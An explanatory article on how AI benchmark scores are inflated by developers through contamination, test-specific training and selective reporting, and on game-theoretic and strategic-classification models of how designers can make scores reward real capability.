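# Designing AI benchmarks that reward real capability rather than score gaming

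## What a benchmark is and how developers respond to it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench's tasks are bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, and a model completes one when its code passes the associated tests. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by user votes. Chatbot Arena uses votes from visitors, who each ask a question, read answers from two models and pick the better one.

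A benchmark's designer sets its tasks, rules and scoring. A developer is the company or group that trains a model and submits it for scoring. The designer wants to know the model's latent capability, the general ability behind the score, which nobody can observe directly. Developers want a high score, and they can raise it through improvement, which increases the latent capability, or through gaming, which raises the score without increasing that capability. Neither term implies a motive, so a developer can game a benchmark without meaning to deceive anyone.

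Gaming is possible because an ability is always broader than a test of it. The textbook chapter *Design*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, uses mathematics as an example. GSM8K consists of school word problems and FrontierMath of problems that can occupy professional mathematicians, yet both are used to measure mathematical ability. A developer can specialise in either kind of problem and neglect the rest of mathematics.

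### What a high rank brings

Investors are one audience for benchmark scores. In *Anthropic*, a note from the financial-data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) assessed whether the AI developer could justify a $965 billion valuation before its stock-market listing. Rolfes rated the durability of Anthropic's lead over competitors 9.0 out of 10, citing first the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. But Rolfes gave this lead less weight because he estimated that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months. He saw firmer protection in a coding product that customers had already built into their own systems.

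Benchmarks have also shifted money and attention across the whole field. In 1987 the first speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links that result to a long decline in interest and funding, and the revival to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet. Company heads now recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. Ehud Reiter, who writes about evaluating language technology, observes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that leaderboard positions are worth real money, especially from investors.

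The value of a given rank is less certain. Computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) all distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as rough aids, mainly to narrow down which models to consider. They made the final choice on colleagues' advice. The pressure to show a top score was strong in language processing and absent in several neighbouring fields. The interviews rely on self-reports, and academics are not developers' highest-paying customers, so the commercial value of a high rank remains unclear. The interviews are still evidence against the idea that buyers simply choose the top-ranked model.

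### When developers began to choose the training data

Designers of machine learning benchmarks used to split a body of data into a training set, which every competitor used, and a test set for scoring. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, describes the usual procedure as training a model from scratch on the training set provided. Since every model had been trained on the same data, a higher score pointed to a better method.

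Benchmarks for large language models typically supply only the test. Developers choose the training data, usually a large part of the internet plus whatever they add in post-training, the stage after the initial large-scale run. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this as the change that made benchmark-specific preparation possible. Moritz Hardt compares the problem to an exam in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A weaker student who crammed can beat a better student who did not, so an examiner who wants to identify the better student has to adjust for the cramming.

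Under the old arrangement, model rankings carried over to new data. Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. That check required control of the training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat it on a commercial language model whose training data is secret.

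### Four ways a score can rise

Suppose a model passes 60% of a 500-item programming benchmark and its successor passes 66%. The successor may be better at programming, in which case it should also do better on programming tasks quite unlike the benchmark's.

A model may score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the answers. When a benchmark's test items appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score partly reflects memory. Contamination can happen by accident, since a developer that collects text from the whole web will also collect any benchmark posted there.

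A developer can also train a model on the test task, which means preparing it for the benchmark's type of task or format without using the benchmark's items. For the programming benchmark, the developer might give the model thousands of practice repairs in the same language and layout, graded by the same kind of test. Chen and colleagues also count training with feedback that matches the benchmark's scoring procedure.

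Finally, a developer may raise its score without improving the model by choosing which result to publish. Reiter describes this on Chatbot Arena, where large companies entered many variants of a model and published only the best result. Some variants will do well by chance. If ten variants each have a true pass rate of 60% on a 500-item test, and their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 63.4% on average. (Variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same items, which makes the real gain smaller.) Chance also inflates the top score on a leaderboard when every developer submits only once, because the top model was probably somewhat lucky as well as good. In one example from *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), two models tied for first place had only a 30.5% and a 29.0% probability of remaining leaders, and the model in third place had a 26.4% probability of leading. Keeping the test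 private does not prevent this, because sampling noise affects scores even when nobody has seen the items.

Selective reporting can also involve the test conditions. OpenAI's published score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench, was much higher than the one Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter calls OpenAI's adjustments gaming but says the company could perhaps justify them. Even if the adjustments are justified, scores from different set-ups should not be ranked together.

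Benchmark rules usually forbid contamination because a model that has memorised an item's answer gives no evidence about items it has not memorised. Contamination can at least be defined, since a given item either was in the training data or was not. Training on the test task has no such boundary. Practice in mathematics prepares a model for every mathematics test, so a rule against it would have to say how close practice may come to the exam. Chen and colleagues note that such preparation is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often do not exclude it. In *Compass and certificate*, an essay on what benchmarks are for, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford writes that such training "is not cheating and still distorts the ranking".

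This kind of practice can produce real skill. A model trained on thousands of practice repairs may well be better at repairing that kind of fault, which benefits customers who have it. Whether the practice was gaming or improvement therefore depends on what the score is taken to measure. The developer has improved the model if the benchmark is called "repairing Python web software", but most of the gain is gaming if people read the score as general programming ability or intelligence. Designers and journalists often settle this question without noticing, when they name the benchmark or write a headline about the result.

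### The designer moves first

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. An example from outside capability testing is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they disclose. Scores jumped after its first edition, and Stanford AIMS Lab attributes the jump to companies learning which indicators counted, rather than to greater openness.

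The law is a warning and offers no guidance on what to build. To provide that guidance, theorists describe benchmarking as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The designer commits to rules that set the tasks, the scoring and what stays secret. Developers see these rules and decide where to focus their effort. A designer who thinks this way judges a benchmark by the behaviour it causes, so excellent questions can still make a bad benchmark if the easiest way to score well is to learn only those questions.

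In the version that Chen and colleagues study, the designer controls only the test procedure. The designer does not know the models' latent capabilities, cannot limit how much effort developers put into preparation, and cannot set the value of a high rank, which customers and investors decide. Developers have to watch each other, because one model can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

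Game theorists predict what developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. For example, two developers, A and B, might have equally capable models and compete for a first place worth 10 units, which they split if they tie. Either developer can spend 3 units preparing its model for the test, which raises the model's score by a few points without making it more capable. The developers' net payoffs are as follows.

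| | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not prepare** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 7 |
| **A prepares** | A 7, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If neither developer prepares, either can raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by preparing, so that situation will not last. If both prepare, a developer that stops drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to stop. Both preparing is the Nash equilibrium, although both would be better off if neither did.

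Suppose the designer now changes the procedure so that overtaking a rival through preparation takes effort worth 6 units. A developer that prepares alone gets 10 minus 6, or 4, when it could have had 5 by doing nothing. Neither developer prepares, and the designer hasn't had to forbid anything or catch anyone. One proposal for raising the effort required is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same task data before scoring it, so that a developer's own preparation adds little. Real leaderboards can be less orderly than this example, because Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games with no Nash equilibrium in which each developer settles on one level of effort.

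### Ranking models and directing effort

In the first version of the example, both developers waste 3 units on preparation, but the leaderboard still correctly shows a tie between two equally capable models. A designer may want a benchmark to rank existing models correctly and to direct developers' future effort toward real capability, and a benchmark can meet either goal without the other. For instance, a small, noisy test may put close competitors in the wrong order while still rewarding, over several years, only those developers who make their models more capable.

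Theorists have built the two goals into different models. In Chen and colleagues' game, the designer earns a reward when the whole leaderboard matches the order of latent capability, minus the cost of running the procedure. Capability is fixed and developers can add only benchmark-specific effort, so the best possible outcome is that they add none. Stanford AIMS Lab's designer instead wants the model a developer chooses to build to perform well across all the tasks that matter in use, with each task weighted by its importance. A proof about Chen and colleagues' designer does not show how to achieve that goal.

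Much of the reassuring evidence about benchmarks concerns only how they rank models. Koyejo describes how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019 and found that accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points while the order of the models held almost perfectly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of using the test set to choose a model's training settings, which textbooks forbid. On two image-style benchmarks and three language tasks, this inflated scores, often by less than other sources of noise, and left the rankings essentially unchanged. In both studies, the competitors had much the same opportunity to prepare. Rankings can change when one developer prepares heavily and another does not.

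A score's absolute level also matters when a benchmark is used to decide whether a system is ready for deployment, a use Koyejo calls the certificate. A regulator who needs a model to be right 95% of the time can't approve it just because it is the best of ten. When a benchmark is used to guide development, Koyejo compares it to a compass, which can still point in the right direction even if the absolute scores are wrong.

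Hardt's position in late 2026 draws on both goals, directing effort and ranking models. According to Quanta Magazine's summary of an October interview, Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The essay accepts all the critics' complaints, including gaming. It still credits competition on leaderboards as the main way the field has advanced, a claim about directing effort, and identifies model rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, a claim about ranking. The repair it describes for unequal preparation, fine-tuning every model on the same data, serves the ranking goal most directly.

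Choosing what to measure remains a separate problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, reviewed the benchmarking industry the same month in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026). He says that raising scores is expensive but developers have a clear method for it, while nobody has an equally clear method for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If a leaderboard's tasks were badly chosen, developers would put that expensive effort into the wrong things, even if the leaderboard ranked every model perfectly on those tasks.

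## Theory: when a scoring rule can reward real improvement

Much of the theory of gaming a score comes from models of students, borrowers and job applicants, who change their behaviour once they learn how they will be judged. Computer scientists call this field strategic classification. Its early papers treated every such change as manipulation and looked for rules that resist it. But in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) point out that people would have no reason to improve if their behaviour could not affect their scores, and they ask instead when an evaluator can make useful effort the best way to raise a score.

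### Effort, activities and features

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an evaluator scores an agent who divides limited effort among several activities. For example, a student might study, cheat in the exam or copy homework answers. These activities raise "features", which are the quantities the evaluator can observe. In this example, the features are the exam mark and the homework mark. Studying raises both marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

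If the agent spends x₁ units of effort on the first activity, x₂ on the second and so on, a feature's value is f(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₘxₘ). Here a₁ is how much a unit of effort on the first activity contributes to that feature, and f is an increasing function, though further effort may bring smaller gains. The evaluator announces a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent divides its effort to get the highest score. The evaluator sees only features, such as marks, so it can't directly reward activities, such as studying. For a benchmark, the evaluator is the designer, the agent is a developer, and the features are results on different tests.

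Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every monotone scoring rule. Under such a rule, doing better on every feature never lowers the score, and there is always some feature the agent can improve to raise it. The simplest kind is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

Whether the evaluator can induce a desired activity depends on how much effort the agent needs to replace it. Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ (kappa) as the smallest total effort, spread over any activities, that yields at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on the desired activity. κ never exceeds 1, since the agent can always spend that unit on the desired activity itself. If κ equals 1, some linear rule makes the desired activity a best choice for the agent, but if κ is below 1, no monotone rule does.

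For a mix of several desired activities, κ is the smallest total effort that can replace one unit of effort divided among them in any proportions. The evaluator can induce the mix exactly when this κ equals 1. This depends only on which activities are in the mix, so an evaluator who can induce one mix can induce any other mix of the same activities. The agent's budget and the curves f affect which weights induce the mix, but not whether such weights exist.

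When κ is below 1, the agent switches to the replacement that takes less effort, loses nothing on any feature and uses the leftover effort to raise the score. The proof for κ = 1 uses duality, a standard result about optimisation problems with linear constraints. Suppose we assign each feature a nonnegative value so that no activity produces more than 1 unit of value per unit of effort. By duality, the most value per unit of effort that the desired activity can produce under any such assignment equals κ. If κ is 1, some assignment therefore exists under which no activity produces more value per unit of effort than the desired one, and the evaluator can use those values as weights after adjusting for the slopes of the curves.

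A linear rule therefore works whenever any monotone rule does, and it can work even when cheating is the quicker way to raise either mark alone. Suppose a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to each mark, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to only one. With equal weights, studying earns 4 points per unit and cheating earns 3, so the student studies.

### Broad training against two kinds of drilling

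Suppose a developer's model is scored on a public test and a fresh test, which the designer writes after training ends. The developer can train broadly, which adds 1 to each score per unit of effort, or drill the public test, which adds 2 to that score and nothing to the other. If the public test has weight p and the fresh test has weight q, a unit of broad training earns p + q and a unit of drilling earns 2p. Broad training earns more whenever q is larger than p, so the designer only has to give the fresh test more weight than the public one.

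The developer then discovers that fresh tests always come in the same format. Drilling that format adds 2.5 to the fresh score per unit of effort and nothing to the public score. The table shows the points each activity earns under three weightings.

| Activity | Public test | Fresh test | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.55 and 0.45 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
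| Drilling the public test | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Drilling the fresh format | 0 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

Broad training loses every time, and changing the weights would not help. It beats public drilling only if q is at least as large as p. It beats format drilling only if p + q is at least 2.5q, which means p must be at least 1.5q. Both conditions hold only when both weights are zero.

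The developer can score higher than with broad training by splitting one unit of effort evenly between the two drills, which gives scores of 1 and 1.25 instead of 1 and 1. Half a unit of public drilling and 0.4 units of format drilling are enough to match broad training on both tests, so κ is 0.9. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, the designer can't fix this by changing the scoring formula. If the score were the lower of the two results, for example, a developer who put five ninths of its effort into public drilling and the rest into format drilling would get 1.11 on both tests, compared with 1 from broad training.

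The designer can change the numbers in the table. If a more varied format cut the yield of format drilling from 2.5 to 1.5, it would take 1.17 units of drilling to replace one unit of broad training. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would then give broad training 1 point per unit, public drilling 0.9 and format drilling about 0.83.

Adding a third test would also help. Suppose broad training adds 1 to its score and a dedicated drill adds 5. Matching one unit of broad training on all three tests then takes 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1 units of drilling. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, every drill earns 1 point per unit and broad training earns 1.1. The new drill would have to be more than ten times as productive as broad training on its own test for the scheme to fail. This assumes that each drill helps on only one test. A trick that raises all three scores faster than broad training does, such as practising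 an answer format they share, would earn more than broad training under any weighting.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

A designer who knows the table of yields and wants a particular mix of activities can use an efficient algorithm to find out whether any rule can induce that mix and, if so, what weights to use. Choosing the best achievable mix can be much harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

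The difficulty comes from activities that a designer can induce separately but not together. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 to a coding score if spent on coding practice, 3 to a mathematics score if spent on mathematics practice, and 2 to both scores if spent on a shortcut. If the designer rewards only one score, the developer practices that subject. But splitting a unit of effort equally between the two subjects adds 1.5 to each score, and the shortcut achieves the same with three quarters of a unit, so no scoring rule will make the developer practice both. With many such conflicts, finding the largest set of activities that can be induced together becomes the maximum independent set problem, a well-known hard problem about networks.

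The problem is easy when all the acceptable activities are compatible, or when there are few of them (provided the designer's preferences over mixes are concave, which roughly means that extra effort on one activity is worth less and less). Ten activities have 1,023 possible combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop a benchmark designer, and not knowing the yields is a bigger obstacle.

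Kleinberg and Raghavan also give an example, relevant to committees that set weights, in which two weightings each induce the same desired pair of activities but their average does not.

### Different agents under one rule

The theorem about linear rules covers a single agent, or several who get the same results from the same effort. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) show in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* that it fails when agents differ. In their example, studying adds 4 to the first type of student's exam mark and some number p to the homework mark, while cheating adds 9 to the homework mark alone. For the second type, the effects on the exam and homework marks are swapped.

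When p is 6, equal weights work for both types, since studying earns 10 and cheating 9. When p is 4, no linear rule works, because keeping the first type honest requires weighting the exam at least 1.25 times as much as the homework, and keeping the second type honest requires the reverse. Grading each student on the lower of the two marks does work, because effort spent cheating on one lowers the mark on the other, which then decides the grade. In a related construction with any number of agents, a linear rule can keep only one honest, while a nonlinear rule keeps them all honest.

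When p is 1, no monotone rule can keep both types honest. The first type gets marks of 4 and 1 from honest study, but 2 and 5 if it spends half its effort on cheating. That beats the 1 and 4 that the second type earns honestly, and the second type can imitate the first in the same way. Alon and colleagues prove that a monotone rule can keep every agent honest if and only if each agent can be assigned an acceptable way to spend effort without creating a circle of imitation. In such a circle, every agent can match the next agent's honest results by gaming, and at least one can exceed them.

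AI developers surely differ in which tests they can easily drill their models for. One may have a large stock of programming exercises and another millions of rated conversations. A weighted total of test scores could then lead each developer to drill for the test it can drill for most easily, while a score based on the weaker result might not.

Pass marks create different incentives from linear scores. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) models a population whose members start from different positions and whose true quality is a weighted sum of features, some of them hidden. The best linear score weights the visible features in proportion to their true weights and ignores the hidden ones, regardless of where people start. With a pass mark, starting positions matter a great deal, because only people just below the mark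 try to raise their scores. Those above it have already passed, and for those far below it, passing would take more effort than it is worth.

In one of their examples, two visible features count equally toward quality. Everyone starts at zero on the first and is spread evenly over a wide range, say −10 to 10, on the second, and nobody will move more than 1 unit. A pass mark of 1 on the first feature gets everybody to move. A pass mark on an equal mixture of the two, which would be best if the score were linear, affects about 7% of people and yields at most a twentieth as much improvement. A regulator who uses a benchmark as a certificate should therefore expect the threshold to motivate developers close to it and hardly anyone else.

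### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

In all these models, the evaluator knows how each activity affects true quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that this knowledge is causal and that every designer of incentives needs it. By their definition, a rule encourages improvement if people's average true quality is higher after they respond to the rule than before, and it encourages gaming otherwise. Applying this definition requires answering the counterfactual question of how the same people's quality would change if they changed the features that the rule rewards.

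Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case the policy improves the applicants. But good engineers may instead be more likely to contribute, in which case applicants will contribute more without getting better at the job. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

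Benchmark designers face the same ambiguity. Suppose the models with the best scores on a competition-mathematics test have also been the most useful to engineers. Training on competition problems may teach a model to reason carefully about everything. Or large, well-trained models may do well at both, in which case a developer who trains a model on competition problems raises its score without making it more useful. Even a strong correlation across past models doesn't show which explanation is true.

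Miller and colleagues prove this point by reduction, showing that a procedure for finding rules that encourage improvement could also be used to find the direction of cause and effect. They start with a set of variables and a list of which pairs are directly linked, but not which variable in each pair is the cause. They then suppose a procedure that takes data and how hard each feature is to change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. To test a link between A and B, they specify B as the quality to improve and make the other features hard enough to change that people will change only A. If A causes B, a suitable rule exists and the procedure must return one. If B causes A, changing A has no effect on B, so the procedure must report that no such rule exists. Running the procedure once for each link reveals all the directions.

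Observational data alone can't generally reveal those directions, so the imagined procedure must get causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that, wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average, which is true in a broad class of models but not in all. Miller and colleagues stress that these are "not hardness results per se". A designer who can run experiments or already understands the causes may find a good rule easily.

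A rule can improve quality even when it rewards something that does not cause quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature X raises quality Y, which in turn raises a visible result Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Changing Z directly does nothing for quality. But if changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people also raise X, which improves their quality.

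A benchmark score is an effect of latent capability, so it is always a Z. Benchmarks can still reward improvement if the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the capability, which is Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition in causal terms.

### Learning from how people respond

An evaluator who lacks causal knowledge can try to gain it by experiment. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, observe that every published rule is an intervention, because people respond to it. Their evaluator first measures average outcomes when no feature is rewarded. Then, for each visible feature, it publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and records how much outcomes improve. Weighting the features in proportion to those improvements gives nearly the best rule for raising outcomes. With d visible features, the procedure takes d + 1 rounds, and the evaluator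 needn't know which activities are available to people or how many features are hidden.

Shavit and colleagues also show that the rule that most improves people can differ from the one that most accurately predicts how they will do. In their car-insurance example, buying a new car makes customers drive more carefully to protect it. Rewarding car ownership therefore reduces accidents, but it also gives a good rating to existing owners who are no safer than before. Similarly, a benchmark that directs effort well may not rank models correctly.

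In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues study an evaluator who periodically refits a statistical model to new data but runs no deliberate experiments. Suppose a university notices that applicants whose parents arrive in expensive cars tend to do well, and gives the car some weight in admissions. Families start renting expensive cars, the correlation weakens, and the university lowers the weight at the next refit. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, after enough applicants, this process recovers the true weight of every feature, given an assumption about how the evaluator chooses between equally good fits. However, the evaluator learns nothing when applicants fake a feature that does matter, because the faked change doesn't affect the outcome.

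Neither method transfers easily to AI benchmarks. Both require the evaluator to observe true outcomes, such as accidents or university results, but nobody can observe latent capability. Both also need many participants. For ten visible scores with a spread of one and a tolerated error of 0.1, Shavit and colleagues' algorithm requires 10,000 fresh participants in each of eleven rounds. There are perhaps a few dozen leading AI developers, and the same ones return every time, remembering earlier rules. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that persistent participants may require different techniques. A benchmark designer would do better to experiment on models directly, by training copies with and without a given kind of preparation and testing both on unrelated tasks.

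### Repeated evaluation

Evaluating the same developers repeatedly helps the benchmark designer, because an improvement made for one evaluation can still raise the score at the next. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study an agent who climbs a ladder of tests. A good result moves the agent up a level, a poor one moves it down, and higher levels bring larger rewards. The agent can raise its observed result by the same amount with less effort through gaming than through improvement, but only improvement adds to its real skill.

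In a single evaluation, the agent would always choose gaming over improvement. Over many rounds, however, a fraction γ of the skill it gains in one round remains in the next. Let β be the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. Each unit of skill gained now reduces the amount the agent needs to gain next round by γ units, which is worth βγ times the unit cost of improvement. The net cost of a unit of improvement is therefore (1 − βγ) times its unit cost. Huang and colleagues prove that if this net cost exceeds the unit cost of gaming, the agent never chooses improvement, whatever tests the designer sets.

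Suppose a unit of improvement takes 3 units of effort, a unit of gaming takes 2, and β and γ are both 0.8. Then βγ is 0.64, and the net effort of improvement is 0.36 × 3 = 1.08. That is below 2, so the condition does not rule out improvement. A one-off evaluation would rule it out, because the full effort of 3 is above 2. If skill faded faster, with γ at 0.3, the net effort would be 0.76 × 3 = 2.28, and no series of tests could induce improvement.

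Meeting this condition does not guarantee honest effort, since the designer still has to space the levels well. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable ladder exists under further conditions. One is that reaching each level itself boosts the agent's skill, as when a teacher gives more attention to a student who has done well. In the example, gaming would have to cost at least 1.43 per unit, which it does, and each level would have to raise the reward by at least three times the boost. The designer could then set the levels five boosts apart, and the agent would reach any level, however high, without gaming. Without the boost, no ladder can sustain skill above a certain limit.

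A scoring rule can perform badly if its designer is too optimistic about the agents. Huang and colleagues simulated a population based on credit scores, let the designer misjudge one quantity at a time, and measured how much of its objective the designer lost. When the designer overestimated by 10% the fraction of skill that lasts, it lost 82%, and every agent was gaming by the end. When it underestimated that fraction by 30%, it lost 0.2%. Mistakes about the agents' patience followed a similar pattern, so a designer who is unsure should assume that agents are short-sighted and forget quickly.

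The assumption that gaming has no lasting value is doubtful for AI developers. A developer can reuse a large set of practice tasks on the next model, as long as the benchmark stays the same. If gaming in the worked example also kept 80% of its value, its net cost would fall to 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, below the 1.08 for improvement, and the advantage of repeated evaluation would disappear. To keep that advantage, the designer has to change the tests often and substantially enough that old practice tasks no longer raise scores but real capability still does.

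### From applicants to AI developers

Some of the theory's assumptions fit AI developers better than the people they were written for. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume an agent who calculates perfectly. Few students do, but an AI company can measure how much each kind of training adds to each score before deciding where to put its effort. The assumption of a fixed budget of effort is also less restrictive than it looks, because they show that an agent who finds each additional unit of effort equally burdensome behaves like one with some fixed budget.

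The assumption about the evaluator fits benchmarks much worse, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes the evaluator knows every yield, whereas a benchmark designer usually has to guess at yields that the developer has measured privately. The model also assumes that yields stay constant relative to one another, but the first thousand practice tasks probably help more than the tenth thousand, so a developer may drill up to a point and then return to broad training. The theorem sharply divides rules that work from rules that cannot, but with diminishing returns the difference would be one of degree.

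Large companies, unlike a single job applicant, can also influence the scoring rule itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) includes a model in which firms put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights toward items that favour them. The return on this effort grows as more depends on the score and as the design process becomes easier to influence. Weights that would have encouraged broad training are of little use if a developer can get them changed.

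Theorists have begun to model AI developers. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats an AI lab as the agent to work out how much each test item should count. But Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, argue that formal models become intractable with many different participants who have unequal information, so they use simulation instead. Six simulated developers divide money among research, safety and product work. They don't know exactly how each benchmark weights six capabilities, such as coding and communication, so they start with a rough guess and correct it when a score differs from what they expected.

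Benchmark scores still drift away from how well the models serve their users, even though none of the three kinds of spending is pure drilling. The simulated benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than users do, and developers follow the benchmarks. Keeping the test items and weights private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues chose many of the simulation's features by hand and present its results as hypotheses to test. Still, the simulation illustrates a failure that preventing drilling could not fix, because the developers are improving real capabilities in the wrong proportions.

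A developer rewarded by rank still wants the highest score it can get from whatever it spends, so competition doesn't change whether broad training or drilling is the better choice. It has more effect on how much developers spend. A developer far ahead of the field, or too far behind to catch up, may see no point in spending anything, while two close competitors may each spend heavily just to stay level.

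## Theory: competition for leaderboard rank

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator scores each agent on its own results, but a leaderboard rewards developers for outranking others. Chen and colleagues built their leaderboard game to find out whether competing developers ever settle on a level of preparation or keep changing it in response to each other.

### The leaderboard game

In the game, each developer already has a model with latent capability θ (theta), which the other developers know. Each developer chooses an amount e of benchmark-specific effort, which Chen and colleagues measure by the amount of practice data. Its model then scores v(θ, e), a number between 0 and 1, and the designer ranks the models by score. A developer that finishes in rank r receives a reward R(r), and a higher rank never brings a smaller reward. Effort has a cost c(e), so the developer's net payoff is R(r) − c(e).

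Practice data tends to become harder to find as a developer collects more, so the cost of each additional unit of effort stays the same or rises. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the score function:

- At equal effort, a more capable model scores higher than a less capable one.
- Additional effort never lowers a score, but it helps less and less, and the score eventually levels off.
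- A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach a given score, and this difference does not shrink as the target score rises.

The proofs rely mainly on the assumption about the effort difference, under which catching up is never easier for a weaker model near the top of the scale than lower down. This assumption could fail if the weaker model's developer has a much more efficient way of preparing. Chen and colleagues handle differences in efficiency by rescaling effort, but the assumption then has to hold for the rescaled effort.

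### Why only zero preparation can last

Chen and colleagues first prove that the ranking follows capability in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no developer randomises. If a weaker model outranked a stronger one, the stronger model's developer could raise its score to the rival's with no more additional effort than the rival spent over the same range. If that effort was worthwhile for the rival, it would also be worthwhile for the stronger model's developer, who would not have settled for the lower rank.

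The developer in last place receives the same reward whatever it spends on preparation, so it spends nothing. The developer just above it has a more capable model and can hold its rank without preparing, so it spends nothing either. The same argument applies to each higher rank in turn, so if the competition reaches an equilibrium, no developer prepares.

That outcome lasts only if no developer wants to break it. Let e(r) be the smallest effort with which the model in rank r can overtake the model directly above it. Overtaking costs c(e(r)) and brings an additional reward of R(r−1) − R(r). Zero preparation is therefore an equilibrium exactly when, for every rank below the first,

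c(e(r)) ≥ R(r−1) − R(r).

If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

The condition covers only neighbours because jumping two ranks at once isn't worthwhile if neither single step is. Under the assumptions, the jump takes at least as much effort as the developer needs to pass its neighbour plus the effort that neighbour needs to pass the model above. The cost of effort rises at least in proportion to effort, so the jump costs at least as much as the two steps combined.

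For example, suppose developer A's model would score 80 without preparation and developer B's would score 78. Each unit of effort adds one point, and first place is worth 10 units of effort more than second. B can take the lead with slightly more than 2 units. A then adds just enough effort to retake it, B adds a little more, and so on until B would need more than 10 units to lead. B then drops back to zero effort. A no longer needs its effort and drops back too, so B can again overtake with slightly more than 2 units.

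If two equally capable developers split the prize when they tie, both can end up preparing. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that capabilities differ and that ties are never broken in favour of the weaker model. They argue that exact ties are rare on real leaderboards.

Their claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium is also conditional. It holds if, somewhere on the leaderboard, the benefit of a higher rank exceeds the effort of preparing to reach it, but they measure neither on a real leaderboard. The condition is most plausible where scores cluster, as on old benchmarks such as MMLU, where all the leading models do well, and on very hard new ones, where they all do badly.

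Chen and colleagues consider only pure strategies, but A and B could also choose their effort at random. In one equilibrium of the example, B makes no effort a fifth of the time and otherwise picks an effort uniformly between 2 and 10 units. A makes no effort a fifth of the time and otherwise picks uniformly between 0 and 8. B's weaker model then finishes first 48% of the time, and the two developers' combined effort averages 8 units for a prize of 10.

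This makes the result more worrying than Chen and colleagues suggest. They describe the main failure of leaderboards as endless preparation rather than a stable but wrong ranking. In the example, no wrong ranking is stable, but the ranking on any given day is hardly more informative than a coin toss.

### Steep rewards and flat ones

The condition compares the effort needed to overtake with the gap between neighbouring rewards, so the division of rewards among ranks matters. Suppose a third developer, C, has a model that scores 75. B needs 2 units of effort to pass A, and C needs 3 to pass B. If the winner gets 10 and the others get nothing, the gap between first and second is 10, so B will prepare. If the three ranks get 4.5, 3 and 2.5, the gaps are only 1.5 and 0.5, so neither B nor C can gain by preparing and the competition settles.

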